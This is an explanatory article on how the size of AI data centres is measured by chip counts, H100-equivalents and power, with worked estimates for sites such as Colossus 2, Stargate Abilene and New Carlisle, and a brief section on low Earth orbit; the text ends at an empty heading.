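# The size of AI training clusters in 2025 and 2026, and forecasts of data centres in orbit

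## What is counted: chips, watts and computing power

Large AI models are trained and run on specialised computers in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings with their own substations, cooling plant and backup generators. The largest sites use electricity on the scale of cities. By late 2026 the computing hardware at Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average, for comparison. Several companies, including the rocket maker SpaceX, also plan to put AI computers on satellites.

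People in the field compare the size of AI data centres by number of chips, electrical power, or "H100-equivalents", which convert a mix of chips into a single unit. Which of two sites is bigger can depend on the measure used.

### Accelerators, and why training needs so many

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Almost all of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks down into many small multiply-and-add steps. Most of these steps can happen at the same time, and an accelerator does thousands at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Accelerators also gain speed by using less precise numbers. Scientific software usually stores each number in 32 or 64 bits, but AI models tolerate 16 or 8, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a peak of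 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a large body of examples. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At peak speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do this, and 100,000 of them would need about a month if they were never idle. The model also has to be split across many chips because it doesn't fit in the memory of one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, and training needs several times more room for intermediate results, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

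The chips then have to work in step. Usually, each group of chips takes its own batch of examples and works out how every parameter should change. The groups exchange and average these proposed changes, then all apply the same update before the next round begins, so a slow link or a failed chip holds up all the others. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that at large scale waiting comes to dominate training time, until adding chips brings no benefit, and that late updates can stop the model from learning at all.

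A training cluster is a set of accelerator chips networked tightly enough to train one model together. How fast the chips exchange data matters about as much as how fast they calculate, and the speed of exchange drops sharply with distance. In the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips from the generation after the H100, each chip reads its own memory at 8,000 gigabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. It exchanges data with the other 71 chips at 900 gigabytes per second and with chips in other cabinets at 50. Amazon follows the same pattern with its Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier, which it built for the AI company Anthropic. Fast links join 64 chips so that they act as one, and a slower network connects these groups across buildings, according to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*.

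### Why chip counts mislead

Companies often announce chip counts, which are easy to understand but nearly useless for comparing clusters that use different generations of chips. SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX, formerly xAI) owns two clusters in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Colossus 2 opened in October 2025 with about 110,000 newer GB200 processors, according to The Decoder, which cites SpaceX's filings for its stock-market listing. Colossus 2 started with about 10% more chips than Colossus 1 had in September 2024, but nearly three times the computing power.

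The figure behind that statement is the H100-equivalent, or H100e: the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. A GB200 processor does 5,000 trillion such operations per second, which is 2.53 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, and 110,000 × 2.53 comes to 278,000 H100e. (Chip makers' data sheets often print a speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip over zeros. The conversion uses the lower one.)

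Custom chips make chip counts even harder to compare. In October 2025 Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, part of Project Rainier, had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running, more than four times as many chips as Colossus 2. But You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that it takes about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to match one H100. The table compares the three sites, using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

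| Site and date | Chips | Power for computing hardware | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 720 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | about 110,000 GB200 | 239 MW | 278,000 | 1,160 |
| New Carlisle, October 2025 | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | 398 MW | 300,000 | 750 |

Even a count within one generation can be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's "GB200" is a module with two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 cabinet holds 36 modules, or 72 GPUs. Someone who writes "50,000 GB200" could therefore mean 50,000 accelerators or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that they usually mean 50,000. Power figures can help check which is meant. SpaceX's filing lists 210 MW for its 110,000 processors, or 1.9 kilowatts each, which is about right for one GPU with its share of the server and far too little for two.

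Power is also a useful measure because outsiders can see the substations and cooling equipment, and because electricity is often what limits a site. But it is a poor guide to computing power unless the chips are known. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW in November 2026. New Carlisle had less computing power (818,000 H100e), although it had more electrical power (1,037 MW).

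### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e is the best single number available for the size of a cluster, but it is based only on a chip's 8-bit speed. The H200, successor to the H100, has the same 8-bit speed and so counts as one H100e, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it about 40% faster. The better memory may be a modest advantage in training, where a chip spends much of its time on arithmetic, but it is a large one in inference (running a finished model to answer users), where the chip mostly waits for data from memory.

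The H100e count also depends on the choice to compare chips by their 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI says it uses 8-bit speeds because most frontier training runs, as far as it knows, use 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk says newer models already train on 4-bit numbers. The H100 has no special hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. The GB200 does 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and its successor, the GB300, does 15,000 trillion, but both count as 2.53 H100e because their 8-bit speeds are equal.

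The computing power figure leaves out the links between chips, which can make it very inaccurate. Fast connections join H100s in groups of eight, while a GB200 cabinet joins 72 chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici, Shan et al., 2026) reports tests on actual hardware in which GB200 cabinets reached up to 55 times the inference performance of an H100, compared with 2.5 times based on rated speeds. That is the most favourable case, but there is a gap in typical cases too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long chains of steps on a task) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

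The H100e count errs the other way for weaker chips, overstating their performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese accelerator of 2025, is worth about 0.8 H100e on paper. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put its real performance at 60% of an H100. ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that own 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.5 million chips, with the best of them concentrated in a few tightly linked data centres, and the other has about 7 million mostly weak chips. ChinaTalk argues that only the first can train a frontier model, and that buying more weak chips would not help the second.

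Finally, H100e measures peak computing power. No cluster runs at full speed all the time, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. A site's H100e total is therefore an upper limit on the arithmetic it can do, and is most useful for comparing Nvidia clusters of similar design that do the same kind of work.

### Which watts

A figure in megawatts also needs a label, because it can refer to the GPUs alone, the servers, all the computing hardware or the whole facility. Epoch AI gives ratios between these, which can be applied to the first phase of Colossus 2. The 210 MW in SpaceX's filing appears to cover the servers, meaning the GPUs plus the processors, memory and connections around them. Server power is about 1.53 times the power of the GPUs alone, so the GPUs account for about 137 MW. Switches between servers and other shared equipment add 14%, bringing IT power, the electrical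 power that the computing hardware needs at full load, to 239 MW. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion bring facility power to roughly 335 MW.

A journalist could accurately describe the same 110,000 chips as a 210 MW cluster or a 335 MW one. The choice of measure determines whether some sites count as "gigawatt" sites. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power but, at the same ratio, about 1,150 MW of facility power.

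Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The PUE that companies publish is instead the ratio of the energy the whole facility uses over a period, such as a year, to the energy its computing hardware uses. It tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling needs the most power on the few hottest days. Google reported an average of 1.09 for 2025. Multiplying IT power by a published PUE will therefore probably underestimate the grid connection a site needs.

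A data centre's average power draw is also lower than its capacity, because machines stand idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that the average is typically 60–80% of capacity. At 70%, the first phase of Colossus 2 would use about 2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, compared with nearly 3 at full capacity.

### Sites, clusters, runs and fleets

The word "cluster" is often used for four different things. Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart, and they need not be networked together. A site can therefore contain several training clusters, and a cluster can also extend beyond one site. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel, Zhou et al., 2025) still ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster in full operation, but it excluded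 Google because Google trains models across several data centres at once.

A training run is one continuous job that trains one model, and it may use only part of a cluster. In February 2025 Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips online, and xAI said it was running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. Other sites divide their chips among several jobs or customers. The company that owns a cluster may not be the one using it. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of them.

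A company's fleet is all the computing hardware it can use, wherever it is located. OpenAI has reported that its fleet had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Colossus 1 had 139 MW of IT power at the end of 2024, so OpenAI's fleet was three or four times as large, depending on what OpenAI's figure includes. OpenAI could not necessarily have trained one model on its whole fleet. The hardware a company uses also differs from the hardware it owns, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its data on chip users.

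Installed compute is the total computing power of the accelerators in operation, for a company, a country or the world. Nobody can count these chips directly. You and colleagues estimate the number sold, mostly from chip makers' revenue and estimated prices, but a chip may not be switched on until some months after its sale. The Decoder reported that the world total, estimated this way, had passed 15 million H100e in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Other organisations, including Google and Meta, which also train frontier models, therefore had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power.

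### Low Earth orbit

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours, and on most paths it spends up to about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this shadow by passing close to both poles and following the line between day and night, so solar panels can face the Sun almost continuously. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge keeps the orbit in position through the year by turning its plane just under one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion round the Sun. At lower altitudes, short eclipses still occur for a season around one of the solstices.

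Orbit is attractive for computing because of its steady power, which SpaceX describes in a filing quoted by The Next Web as "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance cost". A satellite also doesn't have to wait for a grid connection or get building and air-quality permits from a local authority, though it does need licences to launch and to use radio frequencies. These obstacles already affect what companies build on the ground. xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

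## How to estimate the size of one data centre

Companies seldom publish the full specification of an AI data centre, but they can't easily hide the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI works largely from those photographs. Its analysts find a site, date its construction, collect permits and company statements, estimate its power, infer what chips it contains and convert them to H100e.

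### Finding a site and dating it

Epoch AI finds most sites through news stories, company announcements, social media posts and older databases. Its analysts find others by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project, they found new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. The group estimates that its database covered a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity by December 2026.

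Sometimes the analysts know only which county a data centre is in. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they matched Amazon's in Indiana. Without such a match, they look for a combination of features that warehouses and factories lack: cooling units (boxes with fans on top), a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. The substation is harder to spot in China, where a building often covers it.

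Analysts use two kinds of image to date a data centre's construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that show cleared land and new roofs but not individual fans. Commercial images, with pixels of 30 cm or less, do show the fans. Neither kind shows when the chips start work, so analysts estimate that date with rules of thumb. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI assumes that an Amazon building opens about five months after its roof is complete, and adds time if generators or cooling units look unfinished. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, it allowed six months for one building and eight for the next.

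Dating the buildings at Abilene took more work. Epoch AI estimated that Building 1 opened on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had said that Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June, and three months seemed long enough to install 50,000 GPUs. Crusoe, the company developing the campus, announced that the first phase was live on 30 September. In a satellite image from 26 September, cars were neatly parked outside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. For Building 2, Epoch AI used the expected completion date in a Texas state filing, 24 December, and checked it against a mid-January image in which the building looked as finished as Building 1.

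Epoch AI was less accurate about when Buildings 3 and 4 would open. They looked complete from above in late March 2026, and Epoch AI expected them to be running from 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, as its *Changelog* records. For about three weeks, its estimate for the whole site had been double the actual capacity, although its estimate per building was sound.

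The date for Buildings 7 and 8 is even weaker. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly like Building 3 in September 2025. Because it had Building 3 opening seven months after that September, it expected Building 8 to open in early November 2026. But its timeline now has Building 3 opening on 23 May, nearly eight months after September. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would open in the second half of November.

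Forecast opening dates have tended to be too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Based on Epoch AI's later timelines and its usual ratios of facility power to IT power, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in November.

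### Permits and company statements

Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air permit, and the permit application lists the engines. The application may use an unfamiliar legal name. For example, Google's Omaha site appears in state records as Westwood Solutions LLC.

The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008*, which accompanies a draft permit, lists 34 large generators for Building 1 at Google's Omaha site. Each can burn 25.5 million BTU of fuel an hour, or about 7.5 MW of heat. If a large diesel engine turns about 38% of that into electricity, each generator supplies 2.8 MW and the 34 together supply about 97 MW. Seven smaller generators add perhaps 16 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the building's IT power at 79 MW, which means 95 MW of facility power at the peak PUE of 1.2 assumed for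 Google. The generators could supply that with a little to spare.

This check fails at sites without backup for their full load, which Epoch AI reports are increasingly common among the largest AI data centres. The capacity of on-site power plants can also understate a site's load. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, cites permit documents showing that the gas turbines at Abilene have an initial capacity of 360 MW. That is less than a third of what the campus needs, as it also draws power from the Texas grid.

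Permits are also the best early evidence of expansion. *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a July 2026 public notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, describes a proposal to add 24 cooling towers and 72 large generators at Omaha, where Epoch AI expects two more buildings. If the new buildings share the equipment equally, each will have 36 large generators, about as many as each existing building, and 12 cooling towers, compared with seven. The number of generators supports Epoch AI's projection of another 79 MW for each new building, but the number of towers suggests that the projection may be too low.

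Companies sometimes publish the figures. SpaceX had to describe Colossus 2 in its stock-market filing, and Crusoe gave the planned power and number of chips at Abilene in a report on its environmental impact. Grid operators publish lists of large new customers, and a tax agreement with a local government can contain the building plan. These documents can go out of date when plans change. A new photograph of the cooling units shows what is on the site now, but it gives a rougher estimate of the power.

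### Power from cooling equipment

The cooling model uses two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI estimated the capacity of cooling units by fitting statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space, all of which are visible in satellite images. There are separate models for air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines that blow heat into the air, and cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water.

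The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the chips, such as power supplies and lighting. The cooling plant has to handle more than the IT power but less than the whole facility power, so the overhead should fall between 1 and the peak PUE.

Omaha is the showcase for this model, and it also shows how easily a count can slip. In Epoch AI's close-up image, one Google building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The caption gives the model's result as 210.5 MW of cooling capacity and compares it with the water flow in the state permit, 144,480 gallons a minute. Cooling engineers conventionally assume that 3 gallons a minute carry away 15,000 BTU an hour, or 4,396 watts, which amounts to cooling the water by 10°F (5.6°C). The check then goes as follows:

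144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures agree to within 1%. But NDEE's total of 144,480 gallons a minute is for 14 towers in two buildings, with two cells per tower and 5,160 gallons a minute per cell. Seven towers can carry only half of that, about 106 MW. The 210.5 MW makes sense as the capacity of both buildings together, and Epoch AI must in effect treat it that way, since it credits the pair with 158 MW of IT power. If a single building had 210.5 MW of cooling, it would have more than two and a half times what its 79 MW of computers needed.

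Half of the 210.5 MW cooling capacity is 105 MW, or 1.33 times the building's 79 MW of IT power. That is above the 1.2 that Google's peak PUE should allow. A spare tower would explain the excess. If six towers can handle the full load while the seventh stands by, the six carry 90 MW and the ratio falls to 1.14. Either way, cooling capacity is an upper limit on the heat a building produces, and reading the caption's 210.5 MW as the IT power of one building would overstate it by a factor of 2.7.

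The permit is also a less independent check than it looks, because it limits the flow of water, not the heat the water carries. If Google cooled the water by 15°F, the same flow would carry 50% more heat. Epoch AI acknowledges that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point.

### Power from chips

If the number and type of chips are known, there is no need to count fans:

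IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 accounts for switches and other shared equipment, which add 14% to server power. Epoch AI bases it on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72. For that cabinet, multiplying the chip-to-server factor by the server-to-IT factor gives 1.74. Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for other makers' chips when it has no better figure.

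Suppose a company has installed 100,000 B200 GPUs in GB200 cabinets. Each GPU is rated at 1,200 W, according to SemiAnalysis, so it needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 W of IT power, and the cluster needs 209 MW. The whole facility needs about 292 MW if its peak PUE is 1.4, or about 251 MW if its peak PUE is 1.2, as for a large cloud company.

Two other sources give almost the same IT power. Crusoe budgets 130 kW for each cabinet of 72 GPUs, according to its chief executive (AIM Research, *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*). That is 1.8 kW of server power per GPU, which gives 206 MW of IT power for 100,000 GPUs. SpaceX's figures for Colossus 2, at 1.9 kW per GPU, give 218 MW.

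The conversion to computing power is:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

NVIDIA lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for the whole GB200 NVL72, or 10 × 10¹⁵ for each of its 72 GPUs. This data-sheet figure is doubled on the assumption of "sparsity" (zeros the chip can skip), so the speed without sparsity is half that, 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. At that speed, 100,000 GPUs do 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 253,000 H100e.

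The sparsity correction changes the estimate only if you apply it to one chip and not the other. The H100's headline figure, 3.958 × 10¹⁵, also assumes sparsity, so the ratio is 2.53 with sparsity (10 ÷ 3.958) or without it (5 ÷ 1.979). Dividing 10 by 1.979 would double the estimated size of the cluster.

The estimate also depends on the server that holds the chips. A B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server runs at 1,000 W and does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to the server vendor Exxact. At that speed, 100,000 B200s would come to about 227,000 H100e, a tenth less than if they were in GB200 cabinets.

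### From power back to chips

For most sites nobody outside the company knows the chips, and the calculation has to run backwards:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × 1.74)

Abilene has an estimated 824 MW of IT power. If every chip were a B200 in a GB200 cabinet, using 2.088 kW per chip, the site would hold about 395,000 chips, or 997,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is 2% higher, at 1,019,000 H100e, which corresponds to 403,200 chips, or exactly 700 cabinets in each of the eight buildings.

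An older formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a factor of 1.82, derived from H100 servers. It would give 377,000 chips, about 4% fewer than a factor of 1.74 gives. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about which chips are installed.

Part of that uncertainty applies to Abilene. Epoch AI thinks that Buildings 3 and 4 hold the newer B300, because their chillers are slightly larger than those of Buildings 1 and 2 and the timing fits. It infers that they have the same number of servers drawing slightly more power, but still estimates 103 MW for every building. SpaceX's filing implies about 2.0 kW of server power for each GB300 GPU, or 2.28 kW of IT power. If Buildings 3 to 8 all use GB300s and really have 103 MW each, they can power 271,000 of them, and the site total falls to about 370,000 chips and 934,000 H100e, 8% below Epoch AI's figure.

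Guessing the wrong chip generation causes a much larger error. If the same 824 MW powered H100s at 1.39 kW each, as in Colossus 1, it would support only 593,000 H100e.

Epoch AI infers the generation of the chips from who owns them and when the building opened. It has separate estimates of how many chips of each type a company bought in each quarter, and it assumes that they go into service one quarter after the sale. For example, it assigns B200s to a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips to a Google building from the first quarter of 2026. Some of the ownership estimates, such as those for xAI, come from the analysis of data centres, so using them here would be circular. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent ones.

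Estimating a building's computing power from its electrical power requires knowing which chips it uses. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that each of the three finished buildings has 79 MW of IT power, but that Building 1 has 40,000 H100e, Building 2 has 48,000 and Building 3, which opened in mid-2026, has 111,000. It estimates that Buildings 4 and 5, due in 2028 with 79 MW each, will have 304,000 and 401,000.

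A change in the assumed chips can greatly alter the estimate of a site's computing capacity while barely changing the estimate of its power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu in China fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while the power estimate went from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips. In the revised estimate, it replaced most of them with a mix that included the older Ascend 910B and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

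### Reconciling the sources at Abilene

Different kinds of evidence usually give different answers. Epoch AI has six figures for the facility power of each building at the Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, well below the midpoint of 165 MW.

Published figures show why the lower end is more believable. The table converts three of them to facility power per building, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 where the source gives IT power or a number of chips.

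| Evidence | Figure | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, planned capacity of eight buildings | 1.2 GW | 150 MW |
| Oracle, capacity delivered in six buildings | 618 MW of IT power, or 103 MW each | 144 MW |
| Crusoe, chips per building | 50,000 GPUs, or 104 MW of IT power | 146 MW |

Oracle's figure of 618 MW is the strongest of these because it comes from the company that owns the chips. Epoch AI also points out that it is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. An Oracle executive gave the figure on an earnings call in September 2026 and said it was 75% of the site's total capacity, which implies a total of 824 MW.

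The conversion needs the peak PUE, which is higher than the average. Crusoe claims an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 for its data centres. Applying that average to 103 MW would give 124 to 134 MW per building, below the figures from all six of Epoch AI's sources.

Crusoe wrote that each building could operate up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Of three possible readings, only 50,000 individual GPUs, which need about 104 MW of IT power, fits the power that Oracle and Crusoe report. Read literally, the phrase means 50,000 cabinets, or 3.6 million GPUs, and at 130 kW per cabinet the servers in each building would need 6.5 GW. It could also mean 50,000 GB200 modules with two GPUs each, which would match the figure of up to 100,000 GPUs per building in a July 2024 press release on Business Wire. But 100,000 GPUs need about 209 MW, twice the reported power.

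heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* took the other reading and credited the finished site with 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 accelerators, on 1.2 GW. That leaves 1.5 kW for each accelerator, including cooling, when the servers alone need about 1.8 kW.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), a study of the electricity use of AI data centres, settles such conflicts by ranking nine kinds of evidence and using the highest-ranked one available for each site. Reported IT power and validated site power come first, then estimates from the number of racks, the floor space and the building. The number of accelerators comes near the end, and power figures whose meaning is unclear come last. The study multiplies by PUE only when the evidence refers to IT power, to avoid counting cooling twice.

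A fixed ranking of sources is easier to reproduce than Epoch AI's judgement, and it stops analysts from picking the largest number. But it ignores everything below the top-ranked source, including evidence that would expose an error in that source. It also ranks accelerator counts low, whereas Epoch AI trusts them more than evidence from cooling equipment. Both positions are reasonable, because a confirmed number of chips of a known type is excellent evidence, but a number from a press release may be a plan, a maximum or a count of modules.

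### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means a range of about 360 to 700 MW. Estimates of computing power are less certain because they also depend on assumptions about the chips, except where a company has disclosed them.

The cooling model has done better than that so far. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value. However, the analysts had tuned the model on this same reference data to correct larger early errors, so it will probably do somewhat worse on a new site.

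The model gives badly wrong estimates if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which were air-cooled condensers, for evaporative cooling towers. This led to an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Evaporating water removes a lot of heat, so a cooling tower can remove several times as much as a dry unit with fans of the same size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the first estimate.

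The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI lists the type of cooling as unknown and takes its power figure from air permits and third-party reports. The October 2025 count of nearly 500,000 chips, from the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, served as a check and was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI believed were open. Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become rarer because newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

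Photographs don't show what a building is for, either. In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the final size of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. An industry expert had pointed out that a tent-like building Epoch had counted was not for AI, and that five other buildings did not hold the 129,000 H100s Epoch had assigned to them.

Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW for Colossus 1 was consistent with what Anthropic later disclosed. When Anthropic announced its agreement to use the site, it said the site had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs.

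Agreement between sources does not guarantee an accurate estimate, as Colossus 2 shows. Epoch AI had three lines of evidence for the site's power in June 2026. SpaceX's filing implied 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power, while the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. These figures were within about 11% of each other, and Epoch AI chose 946 MW. On 27 November it raised the figure to 1,246 MW and its count of B300 chips from 330,000 to about 475,000, listing the change as a revision rather than new construction. The new power figure is 1.3 times the old one, which is still within the factor of 1.4, but the difference of 300 MW is nearly as large as Colossus 1.

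## The largest sites at the end of 2026, and what a training run uses of them

Since Epoch AI revised its figures on 27 November 2026, Colossus 2 has ranked first among AI data centres in both IT power and computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites in early December.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Chips | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
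| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the sixth-largest site by power is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 473 MW, and the sixth-largest by computing power is Google's northern site at Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100e. The five sites in the table have a combined 4.4 GW of IT power, 28% of the total for the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks.

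Colossus 2's lead in computing power is fairly certain. Even the estimate before the revision, 1,112,000 H100e, is more than Abilene has now. Cleanview separately estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 GPUs, 6% fewer than Epoch AI's 585,000, which would still put it well ahead. Its lead in power is less certain, since New Carlisle was ahead until the revision and the gap is smaller than the usual error in such estimates.

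The order of the other four sites depends on buildings whose opening nobody has confirmed. Epoch AI assumes the last two buildings at Abilene opened on 1 November and the newest two at New Carlisle on 19 October. It also assumes eight more of Meta's tent-like buildings at Prometheus started up on 30 November, when two gas power plants were due to be finished. Without these additions, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e, New Carlisle 686,000 and Prometheus 536,000, and Fairwater Atlanta would rise from fifth place to second. However, Atlanta's figure also includes two buildings that Epoch AI dates to June, a month after its latest high-resolution satellite image of the site.

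OpenAI and Anthropic don't own the chips at any of the five sites, yet one or the other uses four of them.

### How the record changed hands

In August 2024, Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had the most computing power, with 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holders. Three weeks later xAI took the record with 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, which it had built in 122 days, as Ontiveros and colleagues report. xAI doubled the site to 200,000 H100e in February 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware there cost about $7 billion and required about 300 MW in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 costs $47 billion, including the buildings.

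Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle passed Colossus 1 as the largest site in June 2025, with 300,000 H100e. It inferred the date from the age of the roofs, and the first confirmation that the chips were running came in October. By then Microsoft had a larger site in Atlanta, where the first two buildings opened on 14 October with 388,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. If New Carlisle's chips started up a few months later than Epoch AI assumes, Atlanta directly succeeded Colossus 1 as the largest site. Atlanta reached 388,000 H100e with 321 MW, less than the 398 MW New Carlisle already had.

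New Carlisle regained the lead in December 2025, with 471,000 H100e, and grew to 686,000 in March 2026. Epoch AI's June 2026 list also had Meta's Prometheus taking the record with 490,000 H100e in February and again with 760,000 in May. Epoch AI has since withdrawn both figures, and on current estimates Prometheus has never held the record. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gives the site only 419,000 H100e from January to the end of August. Several of the site's tents looked finished in May, but builders were still working around them and at the gas plant next door.

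Atlanta overtook New Carlisle as the largest site on 14 June 2026, when its third and fourth buildings opened, and Colossus 2 overtook Atlanta the next day. These dates aren't accurate to the day, so Atlanta's second period as the largest site may have lasted several weeks or never happened.

### How to read a company announcement

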